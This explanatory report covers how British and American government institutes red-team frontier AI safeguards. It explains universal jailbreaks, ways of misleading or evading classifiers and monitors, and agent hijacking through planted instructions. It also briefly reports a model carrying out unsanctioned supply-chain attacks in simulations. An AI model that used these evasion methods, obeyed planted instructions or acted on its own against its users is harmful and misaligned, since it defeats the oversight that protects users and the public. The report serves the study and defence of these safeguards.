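# How government AI institutes test whether frontier models can be jailbroken

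## What is tested, and by whom

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get help that its safeguards are meant to refuse or block. Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse, from the model's training to the closing of accounts. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, train them to refuse requests for things like weapon recipes, and add further checks in case the training fails. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attack these safeguards to find weaknesses that the developer can repair, a practice called red teaming. They often do this before a model's release, and often with the developer's help.

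In the spring of 2026, a New York Times reporter watched four specialists test a chatbot in a government building in London. They asked it what they would need to make anthrax, and it declined to answer. They kept trying, and it eventually listed materials and equipment and gave them a procedure. The Indian Express carried the reporter's account.

A single prohibited answer may not help an attacker much, because making a weapon or breaking into a well-run network takes many rounds of asking, trying, failing and asking again. If a jailbreak works only for one question in one wording, the attacker has to find another for each later question. Institutes therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. In a hypothetical project that needs 50 prohibited answers, extracting each one separately might take two hours, or 100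 hours in total. If a universal jailbreak took 20 hours to find and added a minute to each question, the total would be about 21 hours, and a longer project would add little. The finder can also share the jailbreak, so that someone with no skill at jailbreaking can use it with almost no effort.

### The layers of a safeguard system

Suppose a stranger with an ordinary account types the anthrax question. It goes to the main model, which the developer has trained on many examples to decline such requests, a process called refusal training. The model usually has little information beyond the current conversation, and it cannot check whether a user who claims to be a vaccine researcher is one.

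Alongside the main model, the developer can run a classifier, a small, fast model that labels a conversation as suspect or not. Some classifiers take the text as input, while others take the main model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A classifier uses little enough computing power to run on every message, but it is crude. If a developer sets it to catch nearly every weapons question, it will also flag many legitimate questions from microbiology students. The developer can therefore add a monitor, a slower reasoning model that reads the flagged conversations and decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has monitors of this type. The monitor can take into account context that the classifier misses, but it doesn't review conversations that the classifier fails to flag.

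Account enforcement works over days or weeks. The developer reviews an account's activity across many conversations and can restrict or ban the account. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, about the model GPT-6 Astra, describes a version in which an account's risk rating also changes the other safeguards. For accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests and the monitoring takes in more context. The last safeguard is to limit who gets the model at all, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept its Mythos model from the public.

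Enforcement over time makes long projects more likely to be caught. Suppose that each harmful exchange has an independent 2% chance of raising a flag. Over 100 exchanges, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, because whatever hides the first exchange from the classifier will probably hide the ninetieth too. Whether the account is banned then depends on signals other than the text, and a test on accounts that the developer has agreed not to ban can't show whether those signals would lead to a ban.

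Figures for a single layer need care for a similar reason. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in refusal training, but the figure is an average over a collection of attempts, and a serious attacker drops the attempts that fail and reuses the ones that work.

### Safeguard evaluations and capability evaluations

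A safeguard evaluation tests how hard it is to get past these layers. Its most quoted result is the time to jailbreak, which is the working time experts spend until a jailbreak meets a stated success criterion. The work often runs in testing rounds. In each round, testers attack a version of the system and report what they found, and the developer then changes the system. If a test ends with no jailbreak found, statisticians would call the result censored, because the time to jailbreak is known only to exceed the time spent. After forty hours without a jailbreak, for example, testers can't tell whether one would have taken another hour or more than a year.

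A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, lists safeguards as a separate area of testing, alongside misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. It also lists breaking safeguards as a method for measuring capability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Testers may therefore bypass refusals in both safeguard and capability evaluations, but how long this takes doesn't matter in a capability evaluation.

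On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people go on to install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked the model for these attacks, so the finding does not show whether it can be jailbroken.

The second case, which AISI published on 1 December, is a capability evaluation. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both broke it, with no human defenders in the network and none of the usual safeguards on the models. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11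 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", even though a setup error had started the models further inside the network than it intended, though without login credentials. That error makes the result weaker evidence about breaking in from outside.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* noted that the models AISI ran on Zero Energy lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how well Astra resists jailbreaks. A criminal with a subscription would have to get past those guardrails first. AISI itself, in the passage that Mathur quotes, counted safeguards and monitoring among the barriers between the simulation and a real attack. The result does suggest that a successful jailbreak could do more harm, because the model can do more with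 its safeguards off.

The headline times are also easy to confuse. GPT-6.2 Astra cracked Zero Energy in "five hours", a few months after AISI's red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's then newest ChatGPT model in "about six hours". The five hours is the running time of the model's fastest run (the median was about 15 hours, according to Engadget), while the six hours is how long people took to defeat a model's safeguards. Astra's test was repeated over twelve runs, which give some idea of how much the time varies. Expert red teaming takes so much human effort that, as AISI wrote in 2024, testers usually try each scenario only once, so a single time to jailbreak gives no indication of the spread.

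In the same post, AISI described a plan to run quick automated tests first and reserve full expert red teaming, which can take several weeks, for models that show a marked jump in capability or worrying results in the earlier tiers of testing. AISI added that the science was not yet mature enough for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

### The two institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced it that November at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The government called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In the spring of 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Besides safeguards,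 they study cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the influence of chatbots on people's opinions.

Published figures for the British institute's funding measure different things. The New York Times account reports £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing but gives no period. Associated Press reporting in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, or about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. At that rate, £360 million would last about six years. The Associated Press repeated the comparison on 30 November in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

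The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. It became CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the work it published in 2025 and 2026 carries the name CAISI. The Associated Press (AP) describes it as tiny and reports a string of departures. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. Former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

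The more serious problem for anyone judging how well safeguards hold is that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. AISI publishes some of its work but shares much of the rest only with certain agencies and companies. The public therefore sees only the government jailbreak tests that the testers choose to publish or that developers choose to describe in their own documents.

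As of early December 2026, neither body has a general legal right to test a model before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share anything and that changing this would take legislation. AISI relies on goodwill, and it lost access for 17 days that autumn when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British arrangements. Two weeks later, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, still asked companies to be transparent rather than requiring it, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

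American testing also depends on the companies' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. The safety pact that President Trump asked the leading companies to join in September 2026 is voluntary too. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding.

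### Kinds of access

The developer decides what to share, so testers of different models, or of the same model in different months, may work under quite different conditions. A tester with black-box access sees only what an ordinary user sees. If this tester sends a prohibited request and gets no answer, they may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a monitor blocked the exchange.

Grey-box access adds some of the system's internals, such as classifier labels, the monitor's reasoning or the text of the policy the monitor applies, but not the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A tester who can read why the monitor allowed one message and blocked the next learns much more from each failed attempt than an outsider would.

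White-box access includes access to a model's weights. When a developer publishes the weights, everyone has this access. One such model is the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose cyber capabilities AISI and CAISI assessed together in July 2026. People who run such a model on their own machines face no classifier or monitor unless they install one, and they have no account that the developer could close. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the model, chiefly its refusal training, and users are free to retrain the model.

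Privileged access is the broader term for any access beyond an ordinary user's. It includes grey-box access and access to versions with safeguards removed, like the Astra models in Zero Energy. It can also simply mean access before release. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI gave the CAISI team this early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the public version.

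## The UK institute's jailbreak times, 2024 to 2025

In April 2024 the AI Security Institute ran baseline tests on publicly available models. It published the results in May in its first technical post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The models are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

AISI assessed five models, which it anonymised as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It wrote that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but its jailbreak results cover only four, omitting Yellow without explanation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) also counted four.

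The testers had black-box access, sending requests through the standard programming interface (API) that any paying customer can use. They wrote one attack for each model, tuned it on a small set of questions, and tested it on others they had held back. Because the attacks had to work on new questions, they were close to what AISI later called universal jailbreaks. Some of the questions came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The rest came from AISI's private set of requests for harmful information that a legitimate user would be unlikely to need. An automated grader, supplemented by human experts, judged whether each reply complied.

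When the testers asked the questions without attacks, most models usually refused, although Green complied with up to 28% of the private set. When they used the attacks, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five tries. Infosecurity Magazine reported this rate as 90% to 100%.

Counting the best of five tries raises the score a lot. If each try had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one of five would work about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). But asking again takes almost no effort, so best-of-five is probably closer than a single try to what an attacker would experience.

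AISI also checked whether the attacks made the models' answers less accurate, since wrong instructions may do less harm than correct ones. It had no answer key for the harmful questions, so it gave the models harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attacks, and found no substantial drop in correct answers. This is indirect evidence that the harmful answers were correct too.

AISI gave the detailed findings to each developer and planned to study safeguards beyond the models. It did not report how long any of the attacks took to develop.

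### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025, after two years of work on more than 30 systems, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which made expert time the headline measure. The report's two main findings on safeguards are that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, and that finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort for one system as for another.

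AISI called the two models Model A and Model B. Their developers released them six months apart, at some point in 2024 and 2025. Finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability in Model A took ten minutes, and the resulting jailbreak had a 98% success rate. Model B took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long by AISI's figure, and required a new and more complex jailbreak, which had an 89% success rate.

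Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the categories that companies defend most heavily. Each time is how long an expert worked to develop a universal attack that achieved a "high rate" of compliance with requests the model had been trained to refuse. AISI did not say what counted as a high rate or how many requests the two percentages were based on. It is therefore unclear whether the tester on Model B stopped at 89% because that met a preset criterion or because more work was no longer improving the result.

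The number of testers is also uncertain. AISI's caption refers to "an expert red-teamer", but Xander Davies (2025), whose team at AISI does this work, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the second model "took us over seven hours". If three people worked side by side for seven hours, the total effort would be 21 person-hours, or 126 times one person's ten minutes.

AISI described its access only in general terms, in the report's appendix. Developers give it API access to versions of their models, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards that differ from the public version's. AISI did not say which conditions applied to Model A or Model B, or whether the testers could see classifier labels or other internals. If the testers had grey-box access to Model B only, an outsider would probably have needed longer than seven hours, and the real gap between the two systems would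 be wider than 40-fold. If Model B was an early version with some safeguards missing, the public version may also have been harder to break.

AISI also didn't name the developers or say whether one company made both systems, whether account enforcement was active, or what the developers fixed afterwards. It didn't explain how it chose these two systems from all those it had tested. It published a single jailbreak time for each system, so the ratio comes with no margin of error.

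AISI warned in the caption that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that its universal jailbreaks reliably extract information that is roughly as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. It did not publish accuracy scores that would let readers check this for Models A and B.

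### Different work behind the two times

The ten minutes for Model A cover finding and applying a weakness that somebody else had already discovered, but not the time spent on the original discovery. For Model B, the tester had to develop a new jailbreak.

There is a good argument for leaving out the work that went into a public jailbreak, because an attacker doesn't have to repeat it. If a developer leaves a published jailbreak working, an attacker really does need only ten minutes. But the time to jailbreak therefore depends partly on what is public on the day of the test. If someone had posted the Model B jailbreak online the following morning, then until the developer fixed it, the next attacker might have needed only minutes to get past exactly the same safeguards.

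So some of the 40-fold difference may be because Model B's developer had fixed publicly known vulnerabilities, and some may be because its safeguards were inherently harder to get past. AISI credited the progress to companies' efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks, new training methods such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, and real-time checks such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It did not estimate how much each contributed.

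Davies said that his team had also come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders had made progress over the previous two years. A team with six more months of practice should be faster, all else being equal, so the comparison may understate how much harder Model B was. Davies called the time taken "a pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones. He also said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take seven hours to jailbreak.

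AISI expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. That seems likely, but AISI didn't measure it, and the expectation doesn't apply to a novice who receives a finished jailbreak from an expert.

Other accounts stated the finding more broadly than AISI did. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the expert time needed was increasing "for certain models and categories of harmful requests", and that the progress was not universal. The UK government's press release from the same day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described a rise from minutes to several hours "between model generations", without mentioning that the comparison involved two systems and one category. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* (2025) then reported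 that the time had risen across multiple model generations. AISI had published one earlier time and one later time, and had not said that Model B was the successor to Model A.

### Differences by provider, category and access

AISI published three more comparisons in the same report, which show how much the jailbreak time depends on what the testers choose to attack. Davies gave the times for the first two in his talk.

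| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (two recent models, biological misuse) | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Request category (same model) | 10 minutes, non-biological | 5 hours, biological | 30 |
| Access to weights | 20 minutes, open-weight | 5 hours, closed | 15 |

Each ratio in the table is the longer time divided by the shorter. AISI's chart labels all three gaps "+10x", which is right for the providers but understates the other two. The three five-hour results may be a single measurement of one well-defended model that AISI used three times, though AISI did not say. If they are, the table contains four measurements rather than six.

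AISI attributed the gap between providers mostly to how much effort each company had put into building and testing its defences, and to which systems it chose to give its most advanced defences. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

The gap between categories arises partly because developers may build monitors that look only for biological misuse, so other requests don't pass through that layer. It's also easier to block a category that has few legitimate uses. A developer can refuse many questions about enhancing a pathogen without losing many customers, but many questions about breaking into computers come from security professionals. Coverage was uneven even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

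These differences help explain why public accounts of jailbreaking conflict. Davies described a model that looks very robust in its developer's documents, while people on social media quickly get toxic output from it. Both accounts can be accurate, because the developer may have concentrated its defences on biological weapons while the people posting asked for something else.

Open-weight models have little protection beyond refusal training, which users can easily remove. The developer also can't fix a copy that runs on someone else's machine. The 20 minutes it took to develop a universal jailbreak may therefore overstate the protection, because an attacker with the weights has other options.

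One possible defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In 2025, AISI saw early evidence that this could work. An October 2026 study of open-weight protein models, listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, found that such filtering was effective and selective, but that further training by a user might undo its effects.

### Does a smarter model resist better?

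AISI found a trend between models' capability and their resistance to jailbreaks that Davies described as positive but small. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well they withstood attacks. A straight line based on GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). Davies recalled that when he entered the field, people expected more capable models to resist jailbreaks better because they would understand what a user was trying to do.

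The robustness scores in this chart come from a public contest, not from timed tests by AISI's experts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest, in which participants competed for prize money by attacking AI agents, meaning models that can use tools and take actions. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), says the exercise identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. For its chart, AISI averaged the success rates of a selection of the attacks. The result may not apply to universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, where a few companies have added defences that the contest may not have tested.

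AISI and Davies concluded that investment, more than capability, had driven the improvements. The weak correlation fits that view but can't establish it, because AISI published no measure of how much any company had invested. The comparison between request categories is stronger evidence. It uses the same model for both categories, so differences in capability between models can't explain the gap between ten minutes and five hours. The most likely cause is that the developer had worked much harder on biology safeguards.

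### Improvement and failure in the same record

Models A and B each had a universal jailbreak, but one took about 40 times as long to find as the other. People who read these results tend to conclude either that safeguards are improving or that they can all still be broken. The results support both conclusions, because a jailbreak can take more effort to find and still exist.

The finding that every tested system can still be jailbroken is strong evidence against any claim that a system can't be. It is of little use for measuring progress, because a system jailbroken in ten minutes and one that takes a month both count as broken. It is also unclear how many systems the finding covers. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by December 2025 but did not say how many had gone through a safeguard evaluation, and one model in five in the 2024 exercise has no jailbreak result.

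Similar success rates can also hide progress. In 2024, the testers measured how often fairly basic attacks worked, and four models complied on 90% to 100% of questions. In the later tests, they kept working until an attack succeeded most of the time, and the Model B jailbreak had an 89% success rate. The second method produces a high success rate for any system the testers manage to jailbreak, so an improvement can appear only in the hours the jailbreak takes.

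"Safeguards are improving" is true of the cases where AISI measured an improvement, but it is easy to overgeneralize. If AISI had compared Model A with the weaker provider's recent model, which took 30 minutes for the same category, the rise from Model A's ten minutes would have been threefold instead of 40-fold. Extrapolating the 40-fold rise would give absurd times of 280 hours after another six months and 11,200 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, after a year. In 2026, AISI's testers needed about six hours to jailbreak a new OpenAI model.

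Even a real increase in jailbreak time at one developer may do little for the security of the field. Suppose five equally capable models each take ten minutes to jailbreak. If one developer's time increases to seven hours and the other four reach 30 minutes, the average rises nearly elevenfold, to 108 minutes, but an attacker who can choose among the five needs only 30 minutes. A model can also become more resistant in one category but not in others. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, xAI's Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological universal jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but had at least as many universal jailbreaks as before in every other category.

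To establish a trend for the field, AISI would have to test many developers' models repeatedly, in the same categories and with the same access and definition of success. It had planned to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, which could have provided this data, but its list of posts shows no second edition as of late October 2026.

Strong safeguards on a model are most valuable when no other available model has the same dangerous capability, because attackers then can't switch to one that is easier to jailbreak. AISI made this argument, writing that good defences on the most capable systems can delay when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare. The delay may be short, since AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from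 a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

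## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025: repeated rounds with inside access

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described months of safeguard testing by AISI and CAISI. The institutes had privileged access, and the companies changed their systems between attacks. These accounts include some of the information missing from AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which did not name the developers it compared or describe what they repaired.

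The arrangements began a year earlier. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the American institute had reached agreements with both companies and planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

### OpenAI: seven universal jailbreaks in four rounds

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's own policy required stronger safeguards at that level.

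OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It backed this up with a classifier for biology content, a monitor and account enforcement.

OpenAI tested these layers separately on difficult examples. The model alone responded safely to about 88% of the hardest prompts, the classifier recognised 96% of biology content, and the monitor caught about 84% of what it should have blocked. If the layers failed independently, the classifier and monitor together would miss about 20% of harmful answers (1 − 0.96 × 0.84). Since the model would give such an answer to about 12% of prompts, about 2% of prompts would get a harmful answer past all three layers. But OpenAI measured each layer on different examples, and a universal jailbreak may make all the layers fail together, so the whole system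 also had to be tested against attacks.

OpenAI gave AISI the means to do both:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the monitor's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before deciding
- test versions in which OpenAI had switched off particular safeguards or account enforcement.

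If the model refuses a request, testers don't learn whether the monitor would have caught the answer. With a helpful-only model, they can easily get harmful answers and see which ones the monitor lets through. Turning off enforcement also lets them trigger the monitor repeatedly without losing their accounts. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers have neither advantage, so some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to find.

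AISI's team included specialists in red teaming and biosecurity. It met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week, and OpenAI built further test versions in response to what the team found.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published with the product on 17 July 2025, reports that AISI found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of attack and repair. AISI did the early testing on o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier set of safeguards. All seven jailbreaks also worked later in early versions of ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI does not make clear whether AISI found others that worked only on the older system.

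OpenAI wrote that it had patched all seven jailbreaks and would give AISI the updated system for further testing. On the day of release, the public had only OpenAI's word that the patches worked. OpenAI supplied the biological questions that the testers used, but did not publish how many there were or how many a jailbreak had to answer to count as universal. It also did not say how long the testers took to find each jailbreak, so readers cannot tell whether the seventh was harder to find than the first.

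By September, AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The seven universal jailbreaks may have been among them, though OpenAI did not say so. In response, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further on particular weaknesses. It also used universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against the monitors, some by hand and some with automated tools, to measure whether the monitors were improving.

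Some of the flaws were in how OpenAI had put the product together. AISI found ways for harmful content to enter or leave without triggering moderation. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because this content never reached it. AISI could find these flaws only because it tested the complete product as well as the individual safeguards.

OpenAI reported that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger over the collaboration. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak that evaded all the moderation required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argued that it would therefore probably notice and eventually ban an attacker who was developing such a jailbreak.

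That claim is weaker than saying nobody can jailbreak the system, and it depends on account enforcement, which OpenAI had disabled for AISI's tests. OpenAI tested enforcement separately by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through its normal review process, and its staff banned every tester who had been active. This is good evidence that the process can catch people who make many suspicious requests. It is weaker evidence that the process would catch someone who receives a finished jailbreak from the person who developed it, because failed attempts during development may have triggered most of the flags on the other person's account.

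### CAISI's finding: a hijacked agent

CAISI also had early access to OpenAI's prototypes for testing biological safeguards. Its best-documented finding at OpenAI came from a July 2025 search for ways an outsider could make ChatGPT Agent act against its user.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain circumstances, they would have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers, but then got around those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking. The full attack worked about 50% of the time. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. CAISI immediately reported the attacks to OpenAI, which fixed the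 vulnerabilities within one business day.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, explains how agent hijacking works. An attacker puts malicious instructions in an email, website or other material the agent may read during a task, and the agent follows them. CAISI described this as a new form of an old computer security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate instructions it should trust from data it shouldn't.

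Agent hijacking differs from a jailbreak in that the attacker is a third party rather than the user. The user asks for something legitimate, and the third party makes the agent do something else. The agent may be allowed to take that action. For example, sending a file to a colleague is fine if the user asked for it, but it is theft if the instruction came from a stranger's web page. A classifier that looks for help with weapons would not block this, and banning the account would punish the user for someone else's attack.

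The repairs also differ. Part of CAISI's attack relied on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often correct with a specific change to the product. OpenAI's one-day fix is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it could repair a universal jailbreak. It also doesn't show that OpenAI solved agent hijacking in general, since an agent protected against one attack may still mistake untrusted instructions for trusted ones.

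A 50% success rate is serious if the attacker can try again, although repeated attempts may not be independent. In CAISI's earlier experiments on agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average attack success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%. The agents evidently resisted some tasks much more consistently than others.

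### Anthropic: successive versions of one defence

At Anthropic, the two institutes concentrated on Constitutional Classifiers, the company's main defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what its models may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making certain chemical weapons. Anthropic then uses the rules to generate artificial examples and trains classifiers on them. In the early design, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output.

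In Anthropic's own tests, that design cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse 0.38% more harmless requests. These drawbacks limit how the company can respond when testers find a weakness, because stricter or larger classifiers make the product worse or more expensive for ordinary customers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave the two institutes. They tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release, and found weaknesses both before and after release. They received prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic also shared documentation of how the safeguards worked, the vulnerabilities it already knew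 about, and the specific requests its policy prohibited. The teams were in contact every day during critical periods.

The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so unlike ordinary users, they could tell whether a blocked attempt had almost got through. OpenAI gave AISI similar grey-box access by sharing the monitor's written reasoning.

Testers can also use unprotected models to check whether a jailbreak makes answers worse, by comparing jailbroken answers with those the model gives freely. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32% under two kinds of jailbreak. AISI had found no substantial loss of accuracy from the basic attacks it used in 2024, so getting past stronger safeguards may now make a model's answers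 less accurate. The Anthropic researchers warned against relying on this, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

Some of the attacks Anthropic lists misled a classifier about the conversation it was checking, and others disguised harmful requests or answers so that the classifiers did not detect them. Anthropic calls some of these attacks "prompt injection". CAISI uses that term for agent hijacking, but here the user who wants the prohibited answer writes the misleading text, so the attack is part of a jailbreak.

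The institutes also built automated systems that improve an attack step by step. Shortly before Anthropic published its account, they used one of these systems to turn a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one. Anthropic wrote that it was using the result to improve its safeguards, which suggests that it had not finished fixing the weakness.

Anthropic blocked the attacks that misled the classifiers and trained its detection systems to recognise more kinds of disguise. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards because it concluded that blocking that particular attack would leave the underlying weakness in place.

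This may be the redesign that Cunningham and colleagues later described. They replaced the separate classifiers for questions and answers with one that reads each answer together with the conversation that produced it. An answer that looks harmless by itself can be clearly harmful when read with the question. The weaknesses they set out to fix resemble those in the September account, but when Anthropic announced the new design in January 2026, it credited only "additional adversarial testing" and did not name the institutes. The institutes probably contributed to the redesign, but this is not confirmed.

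The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed only about 10% of traffic on to the larger one. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all the test questions past this cheaper version. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic then developed another version, which also uses the main model's internal activity.

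### Finding, patching and retesting

At both companies, the work followed the same cycle. The testers received a version of the system, attacked it, and reported the jailbreaks that worked. The developer checked that it could reproduce each jailbreak and worked out which safeguards had missed it. It then repaired those safeguards, added the jailbreak to its own tests, and gave the testers a new version.

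Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) describes how the company can respond quickly to a reported jailbreak by having a language model write many variations on it and training a new classifier on them. Producing the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing it takes one or two hours, but deploying it may take days. Anthropic expected such adjustments to take one to ten days in total, and changes to the system's basic design to take weeks or months.

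To see whether such training also stops attacks that the developer hasn't seen, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming into halves by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, which suggests that a patch can protect against more than the attack that prompted it. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier and had no opportunity to probe the new one and adapt. The new classifier also flagged 21.5% of a set of ordinary biology questions, up from 17.9%.

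CAISI and AISI's agent-hijacking experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed how much it can matter to adapt attacks to the model being tested. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of those attacks worked only 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for the upgraded model, and the strongest worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. These were hijacking attacks, not jailbreaks, but the same lesson applies to retesting jailbreak defenses. Repeating an old attack after a patch shows only whether the patch blocks that attack, so testers have to look for new attacks to learn whether the system has become harder to break.

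The cycle therefore improves the product, but it doesn't produce a single score for its robustness, because each round tests a different system. OpenAI's seven universal jailbreaks came from testing that began on o3 with older safeguards and led to repairs in ChatGPT Agent, so they were not all flaws in one finished product. OpenAI published only the total, and the average of 1.75 jailbreaks over four rounds means very little without the count for each round. If AISI found four in the first round, then two, one and none, the safeguards were probably improving. If it found one, one, two and three, they may not have been, or the testers may have been learning faster than the developer could make repairs.

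Working times from successive rounds can't be added together either. Suppose that testers need two hours to jailbreak the first version of a system, five for the second and nine for the third. The total of 16 hours measures the testers' work, not the time an attacker would need to break the third version. The developer will presumably patch that version too. If it releases the fourth version without another test, nobody will have measured how long it takes to jailbreak the system that the public uses, and the developer can only hope that it takes more than nine hours.

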